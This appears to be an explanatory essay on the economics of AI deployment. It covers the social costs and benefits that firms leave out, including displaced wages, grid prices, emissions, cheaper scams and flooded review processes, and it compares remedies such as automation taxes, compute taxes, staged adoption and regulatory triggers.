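Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises their pay by $11,000 next year. A worker who can borrow at 5% comes out ahead, because next year's gain is worth almost $10,500 today. But one with no savings may have to miss rent payments in the meantime, and might accept the change only if next year's raise were $13,000. Firms compare present costs with future gains at market interest rates, so they give a short, severe loss of income less weight than the person who suffers it does. Beraja and Zorzi describe this as a conflict over how firms and displaced workers value the effects of automation over time.

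In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation would cause harm even if no rival lost a sale. The harm comes mainly from speed, because the same amount of automation does less damage if workers have longer to adjust. In their full simulation, slowing automation to the best speed raises welfare by 4%, and slowing it brings important gains even when social insurance is generous. They get this result without assuming that the government wants to redistribute income.

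The case for a slower pace seems stronger here than in the layoff model, because it doesn't depend on owners' spending or the number of firms. It does depend on governments being unable to give displaced workers enough money when they need it. The simulation also predates most business use of generative AI, so the 4% is not an estimate for AI. The same mechanism would do more harm if AI displaces people faster than earlier machines did, and less if AI tools help people change occupation quickly.

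### Electricity bills and emissions

A company pays for the electricity that its AI uses, but its demand can also raise the price for everyone else. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. Its independent market monitor recalculated the auction for 2025–26 without data centres and found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost. That is about $140 for each person the grid serves, although customers do not share the cost equally and the figure includes data centres not used for AI.

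Much of that money is a transfer from electricity customers to the owners of power plants. Economists usually treat such price rises as less serious than pollution, because one group gains what another loses and higher prices encourage new supply. But a household that never chose to use AI still pays more. Resources are also wasted if a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens.

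Rising demand does not always increase bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that US states where electricity use grew faster had tended to see smaller price rises since 2019. More customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. The effect probably depends on spare capacity, because keeping every plant available costs much more when capacity runs short, as it has in PJM.

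Carbon emissions are a more straightforward externality because they harm people who take no part in the electricity market. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate, published in 2023, is that each tonne does $190 of damage, which brings the total to about $34 billion a year. The company with a million chatbot questions would cause about $25 of damage. Neither figure is a good guide to agents, which can use far more electricity on one job than a chatbot uses on one answer.

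The IEA expected these emissions to reach 300 to 500 million tonnes by 2035. It also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as those that help run factories and buildings more efficiently, could prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by then. The potential saving is larger but less certain. Data centres emit carbon whenever they run on fossil fuels, while the saving depends on thousands of other organisations adopting the right tools, and the rebound effect could cancel part of it.

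### Cheaper crime

Criminals also need their earnings to cover their costs. Suppose a personalised scam email has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1,000, so sending it is worth $1 on average. If researching the victim takes $5 worth of a person's time, the scam loses money. If AI does the research for five cents, the scam earns 20 times its cost on average, and it becomes profitable to target individuals who weren't worth the effort before.

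Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do this work. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups, which received ordinary spam, emails by human experts, personal emails researched and written by AI alone, or AI emails that a person had helped with. Of those who received an email from AI alone, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary spam. The study measured clicks rather than thefts, and the participants had agreed to take part. Still, the result suggests that AI could match expert work for a small fraction of the cost, which matters more for the amount of crime than whether it could do better.

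The company selling the model loses little when someone misuses it, unless a court or regulator holds it responsible. Its restrictions also have limited effect, because open-weight models reached the hacking ability of the best closed ones six or seven months later. Defenders benefit from the same fall in price, since they can use AI to filter email and find weaknesses. The danger is greatest for people and small organisations with no one to set up those defences.

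### When effort no longer filters anything

Many shared systems have relied on participation taking effort, often without anyone planning it. A long, specific job application used to show that the applicant was interested and could write. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on the website Freelancer.com before and after AI made them easy to produce. Employers had valued tailored letters, and workers who wrote them had tended to do better work. After AI arrived, employers could learn much less from the letters. In a simulated market where they could learn nothing from them, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

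Each applicant gained by using AI, but together they made the letters nearly useless. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this kind of problem an arms race, because better AI-assisted work raises the standard that everyone has to meet. The paper identifies two other costs that people ignore when they decide how much to rely on AI. Their reliance adds to the risk that many users fail together. It also means they practise less, which erodes a stock of human skill that others depend on too. The paper does not measure these costs.

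Flooding can also use up the time of people who check submissions. The developers of curl, free software that billions of devices use to transfer data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, by mid-2025 only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real flaw, and about a fifth looked like worthless AI output. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for each real flaw. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

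Yet AI also gave curl some of its best reports. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. These reports were better because a skilled person had chosen the tools and checked the results. AI also let many people send plausible reports without doing either, and the number of those people overwhelmed the team.

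### Benefits that companies leave out

A company also ignores benefits that it can't charge for. The most direct one goes to customers who pay less for a product than it is worth to them. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implies a total benefit of about $97 billion in 2024. AI companies earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States that year. People find such questions hard to answer, and the value would drop if a rival product were available, but even a quarter of the estimate would be more than three times the revenue.

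Customers have usually received most of the value of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the gains from their innovations in the United States since 1948. Strong competition widens the layoff model's over-automation gap, but it also forces firms to pass more of their savings on to buyers. Adding the full value of lower prices to the model's lost profits would be a mistake, because much of what customers save is money that firms lose.

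Companies also learn from one another's research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that research by US firms brought society a return of 55%, compared with 21% for the firms themselves. The 55% accounts for firms taking customers from each other. AI companies probably create large benefits for others, since competitors copy their methods and some companies publish their models. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore replace too many workers while also doing too little of this research.

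AI can also reduce the sharing of knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russian and Chinese whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Programmers got faster answers in private, but fewer answers were available to everyone else, including the companies that train AI on them.

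Lower prices also make services available to people who could not afford to have a human provide them. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary school students practised English with a GPT-4-based chatbot, guided by teachers. De Simone and colleagues (2025) report that students with a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Students without a place got no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may come from the additional teaching time. A school that cannot afford tutors would care less about what caused the improvement than about the price, and the price of the AI has fallen a long way since the trial.

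## How can a decision to deploy take those costs into account?

A company normally deploys AI when the saving exceeds its own costs. A wider rule includes everyone else:

*deploy when private gain + outside benefit > outside harm*

The outside harm is the hardest part to value because it often depends on how many other companies also deploy. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to value the harm at the scale of use they forecast for the whole market, not today's scale.

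### When every deployment looks harmless

In an invented example, 200 companies can offer an AI agent that files permit applications with the same public office. Each company that offers it gains $1 million a year, and its customers gain $200,000 beyond what they pay. Every application delays all the others, so the harm rises with the square of total use. If *n* companies offer the agent, the delays cost other people $10,000 × *n*² a year.

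| Companies offering the agent | Harm added by the last one | Total benefit | Total harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0.21 million | $13 million | $1 million | +$12 million |
| 60 | $1.19 million | $72 million | $36 million | +$36 million |
| 120 | $2.39 million | $144 million | $144 million | 0 |
| 200 | $3.99 million | $240 million | $400 million | −$160 million |

Ten companies already offer the agent. Each of the other 190 calculates that joining those ten would add $210,000 of harm, far less than the $1.2 million benefit, so all 190 go ahead. Their honest assessments add up to about $40 million of harm, but the actual increase is $399 million.

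If each company instead assumed that the other 199 would deploy, it would count $3.99 million of harm and stay out. That would also be a mistake, because there would be a large net benefit if 60 companies offered the agent. The forecast has to include how companies respond to the rule, and no company can tell on its own whether it should be one of the 60. A regulator could limit the number, or charge each company about $1 million a year, which is the harm added by the 60th company minus the outside benefit. If companies differed in how much they gained, only those that gained most would deploy the agent under the charge.

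Not every harm grows like this. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so today's estimate works reasonably well for a single company. Other harms level off. A second good, free tool for writing scam emails does little extra harm once criminals already have one.

### What "marginal risk" captures and misses

AI companies publish safety frameworks that define when a model needs extra protection before release. Many of these frameworks are based partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Versions of Anthropic's policy from 2024 and 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution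 to the risk would then be small.

This reasoning accounts for substitution. Withholding a model changes very little if customers would switch to an equally capable rival. In the permit example, a company that stays out does not prevent delays if another company files the same applications.

But the baseline moves with every release. If ten successive models each raise a risk by 10% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly avoids this problem by measuring how much more a model helps with biological weapons than the tools available in 2021 did, so earlier increases still count.

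Marginal risk also gives little indication of how much a model will be used. A model with no new capabilities that costs half as much may greatly increase total use, including harmful use. Because the frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control, a company can follow one fully without considering lost wages or electricity bills.

### Which remedies change the decision to automate?

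In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas judge six remedies for lost wages by whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task. In the seven-firm example, firms automate 65% of tasks although 35% would be best for them jointly, a gap of 30 percentage points. Applying the paper's formulas to that example gives these results:

| Remedy | Version tested | Gap that remains | Falk and Tsoukalas's verdict |
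|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | 0.30 per task | None | Corrects the problem |
| Retraining | Workers recover 60% of lost pay, not 30% | 17 points | Partly corrects it |
| Worker shareholding | Workers receive all profits | 26 points | Partly corrects it |
| Bargaining | Four of the seven firms hold back together | 21 points on average | Does not correct it |
| Basic income | Any amount | 30 points | Does not correct it |
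| Profit tax | Any rate below 100% | 30 points | Does not correct it |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending however many jobs a firm cuts, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice. A 20% profit tax takes a fifth of the profit from every choice, so the most profitable one stays the same. Retraining makes automation less harmful. In the version in the table, it raises the joint optimum from 35% to 50% of tasks, while the firms' own choice barely changes. An agreement among four firms would help, but each of them would earn more by leaving it.

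The ranking applies to only one cost. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers suffer because they can't borrow, and a basic income would help them directly. Falk and Tsoukalas also recognise that every remedy has effects outside their model, so a poor ranking is not a reason to reject a policy that has another purpose.

### Deriving the tax

Each automated task costs the sector sales worth 0.35 of that task's wage, of which the firm that automates bears only 0.05. The tax has to cover what the other six lose:

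*tax per automated task = loss in sales × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30*

A firm's net saving on its first automated task then falls to 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35, and the firm stops automating at 35% of tasks, which is the joint optimum. Economists call a tax equal to the outside harm a corrective or Pigouvian tax. In this example, the tax doubles the cost of using AI from 0.30 to 0.60 per task.

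The tax raises 10.5% of the original wage bill, and its effect on firms depends on who receives the money. If the government returns it to firms in equal payments, their profit gain from AI rises from 1.6% of the wage bill to 6.1%. If the government spends it elsewhere, firms are worse off than they would be without AI, by 4.4% of the wage bill, so they would have good reason to oppose the tax.

Paying the money to displaced workers reduces the harm. When the equations include these payments, the tax falls to 0.21, workers recover 51% of their lost pay, and firms automate 45.5% of tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas hope retraining could have a similar but more lasting effect, so that the tax would shrink over time.

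### How the tax could fail

To tax automation, a tax office would need to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchases of AI and audits. These would work best for firms that replace existing staff. A new accounting firm that builds its work around AI never employs clerks, so its payroll records show no change.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. In the model, waste grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the right rate, so a tax at half the right rate removes three quarters of the waste. But a tax at twice the right rate causes as much waste as no tax at all.

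In the model, every automated task takes pay from a worker. In practice, AI also helps people do their own work, such as a nurse writing notes faster or a translator taking on more clients. Korinek and colleagues put the share of AI use that automates work at 50% to 75%, so a tax on all use would also fall on the 25% to 50% that assists workers. Exempting that use would give firms an incentive to claim they are assisting workers when they are replacing them.

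A firm could avoid the tax by sending the work abroad. In the example, an AI task costs 0.60 with the tax, but a foreign contractor might charge 0.45 for the same AI work. The firm's workers would still lose their pay, and the government would collect nothing. Falk and Tsoukalas propose international coordination or a border charge like those for carbon. A border charge on services would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell who or what produced a spreadsheet sent by email.

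Whether the right policy is a tax or a subsidy depends on how much of their old pay displaced workers recover. If they find better jobs and recover 120%, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy of about 0.09 per task. A tax of 0.30 would then cause about 20 times as much waste as doing nothing. A government that considered 30% and 120% recovery equally likely would do best, in this model, with a tax of about 0.11, halfway between the two correct rates. This is a good reason to start with a low tax and adjust it as evidence on displaced workers' earnings comes in.

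### Taxing tokens or compute instead

Governments could more easily tax something AI companies already measure. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on tokens, chips, cloud computing and data centre electricity, as well as taxes on employers that automate or lay people off. A tax on tokens or compute would require fewer tax returns, because a few companies sell most of both.

The disadvantage is that token counts measure how much AI is used, not how many workers it displaces. A coding agent can use millions of tokens in a day while helping a programmer who keeps their job, whereas a system that replaces a receptionist may use far fewer.

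Technical progress would also reduce the tax on each task. If the compute needed for a task falls by two-thirds each year, a compute tax that starts at 0.30 per task falls to 0.10 after one year and 0.03 after two. A percentage tax on the price of AI has the same problem. A 100% tax adds 0.30 to a task when AI costs 0.30, but only 0.05 when AI costs 0.05, although the lost sales are just as large. To keep the tax at 0.30, the government would have to raise the rate to 600%.

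Compute taxes suit harms that grow with the amount of computing, but even for those harms a more direct tax is usually better. A data centre running on hydropower would pay as much compute tax as one running on coal, while a carbon tax gives both a reason to choose cleaner power.

Governments could also stop subsidising AI. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025, although not all of that was for AI. Ramzanali also notes that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. An employer that replaces a worker with AI may therefore also reduce public revenue, a loss that firms have no reason to count.

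### When harm is uncertain and hard to reverse

So far the size of the harm has been known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that may turn out to be dangerous after much of the economy has come to depend on it. Their rule for adopting it in one sector is roughly:

*adopt when yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck*

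Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster. If it will, a disaster has about a 5% chance of happening in any given year, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. A sector that adopts it therefore starts with a 0.5% yearly risk of a disaster that leaves it stuck with the technology, so adoption is worthwhile only if the loss would be less than 200 times the yearly gain.

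Each year without a disaster is evidence that the risk is lower. After 20 such years, the 20% chance has fallen to about 8%, and it makes sense to adopt the technology in sectors where it could do more damage. The best path is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

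In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes it more dangerous. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, however, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

To keep firms from adopting AI too early, Acemoglu and Lensman would set a different tax for each sector, or ban the technology in the riskiest sectors until it has proved reasonably safe, which they call a regulatory sandbox. A uniform tax can slow adoption overall but can't change which firms adopt first. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy, so they would adopt early even though their sector should wait.

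The numbers are sensitive to the assumed growth rate. For a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times its output and firms would bear half of that, the formula gives a starting tax of 71% of output with growth at 2.6%, but 500% at 3.8%, because it divides by the gap between the 4% discount rate and the growth rate. The model also works only if growth stays below 4%, so it can't represent the explosive growth that GATE predicts. The case for caution is more convincing than the specific figures of 40 or 60 years.

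### The cost of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how widely it uses the technology. Gans (2024) challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals problems sooner and gives regulators a chance to respond. The argument is stronger when firms can easily stop using AI.

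An example shows why both sides can be right. Suppose an AI service would bring society $10 million a year, but there is a 5% chance that using it at full scale for a year would do $300 million of permanent damage. After that year, everyone would know whether it was harmful.

| First-year choice | Gain | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | $10 million | $15 million | −$5 million |
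| Pilot at a tenth of full scale | $1 million | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best if laboratory tests would reveal the danger within the year. If the danger would show up only in use, a year of waiting would provide no information about it, whereas the pilot would provide that information with a tenth of the expected loss from full deployment.

Delay also gives up benefits that the firm would never receive, such as the value users get beyond what they pay. Even the threat of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

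### Deploying in stages

Companies have their own reasons to deploy AI in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that uncertainty about how fast AI will improve makes both waiting and small pilots more valuable to a company. If the company learns enough from using AI in its own work, its best plan is to run a pilot now and make the expensive, irreversible changes later.

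A firm's pilot can show whether AI works for that firm, but it is a poor test of harms that depend on total use. Delays would cost $4 million if 20 companies used the permit agent and $400 million if 200 did. Multiplying the 20-company cost by ten would predict only $40 million.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose limiting how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, and changing the limit as evidence arrives. They assume the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. A limit still works because a company that has seen worrying evidence can stop below it, which also protects everyone else. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result in their model, even if the regulator has misjudged what the company knows or wants. They doubt that AI already justifies such a limit, and leave open who should set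 one and how to enforce it.

Forecasts matter because governments need time to respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends preparing responses in advance and activating them when evidence appears. The level at which preparation should begin is:

*trigger = level at which the response must be ready ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(years of preparation)*

Suppose a wage insurance scheme takes 18 months to set up and has to be ready when AI does 5% of all work. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, that share starts at 1.4% in mid-2026. Spreading each scenario's growth evenly up to 2030 gives these triggers:

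| Scenario | Yearly growth in the share | Share at which to start preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.35-fold | 3.2% |
| Substantial | 1.85-fold | 2.0% |
| Extreme | 2.4-fold | 1.3% |

Anyone who took the extreme scenario seriously would already be preparing for it, but preparing doesn't require certainty. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm should the scenario happen, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Imposing a tax or a limit costs more than preparing one, so it should require stronger evidence.

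The choice of indicator matters as much as the level. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, if wages are flexible, pay for cognitive work falls steeply with little unemployment. A trigger based on unemployment alone would miss that fall in pay. Displaced workers' later earnings would be a better guide to the layoff problem, although they take a year or two to measure.

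### Laws, commitments and proposals in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to consider effects at scale. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harms to society that can spread widely because of a model's abilities or reach. The law presumes that this group includes any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Commission can also designate a model partly for its reach, for instance if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

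The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. But each company assesses its own models, and the Act does not require anyone to add up the lost wages or electricity use from all companies' models and limit the total. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, follow the sector-by-sector approach that Acemoglu and Lensman favour. Those rules protect the people a system makes decisions about, but they do not protect workers in general from automation.

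Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes US government responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. The first stage includes wage insurance and incentives for firms that keep their workers and move them into other roles. At 10%, the main measure is larger unemployment benefits, and governments would also consider rewarding firms that reduce staff gradually. The last stage might include a basic income and new taxes. Of these measures, the incentives to retain workers or slow layoffs would most directly affect a firm's decision to automate.

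Anthropic's plan responds to total effects, since unemployment reflects what all firms do together. It also recommends watching wages and labour's share of income, which would help with the problem of falling pay. But the plan reacts mostly to damage that has already happened, and US unemployment was still only 4.0% in November 2026. Anthropic has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, and concedes that voluntary action cannot replace government rules that apply to every company.

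Economists have called for action without agreeing on a policy. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement that AI could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They urged leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. The statement covers effects on the whole economy but proposes no tax, limit or trigger, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

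Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They judge each policy by its effects on welfare and on people's power over their own lives, how practical it is, and whether it would still work in very different futures. The last test is useful when nobody knows whether displaced workers will end up better or worse off.

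A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies and recommends phasing in support centred on a negative income tax, which pays people more as their earnings fall. The assessment used automated evaluation by multiple AI agents, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with real workers.

A negative income tax would still reduce over-automation more than a basic income of the same total cost, because workers who lose their pay would receive more than those who keep it. If the negative income tax replaced a further quarter of displaced workers' lost wages, the gap in the seven-firm example would narrow from 30 points to 19.
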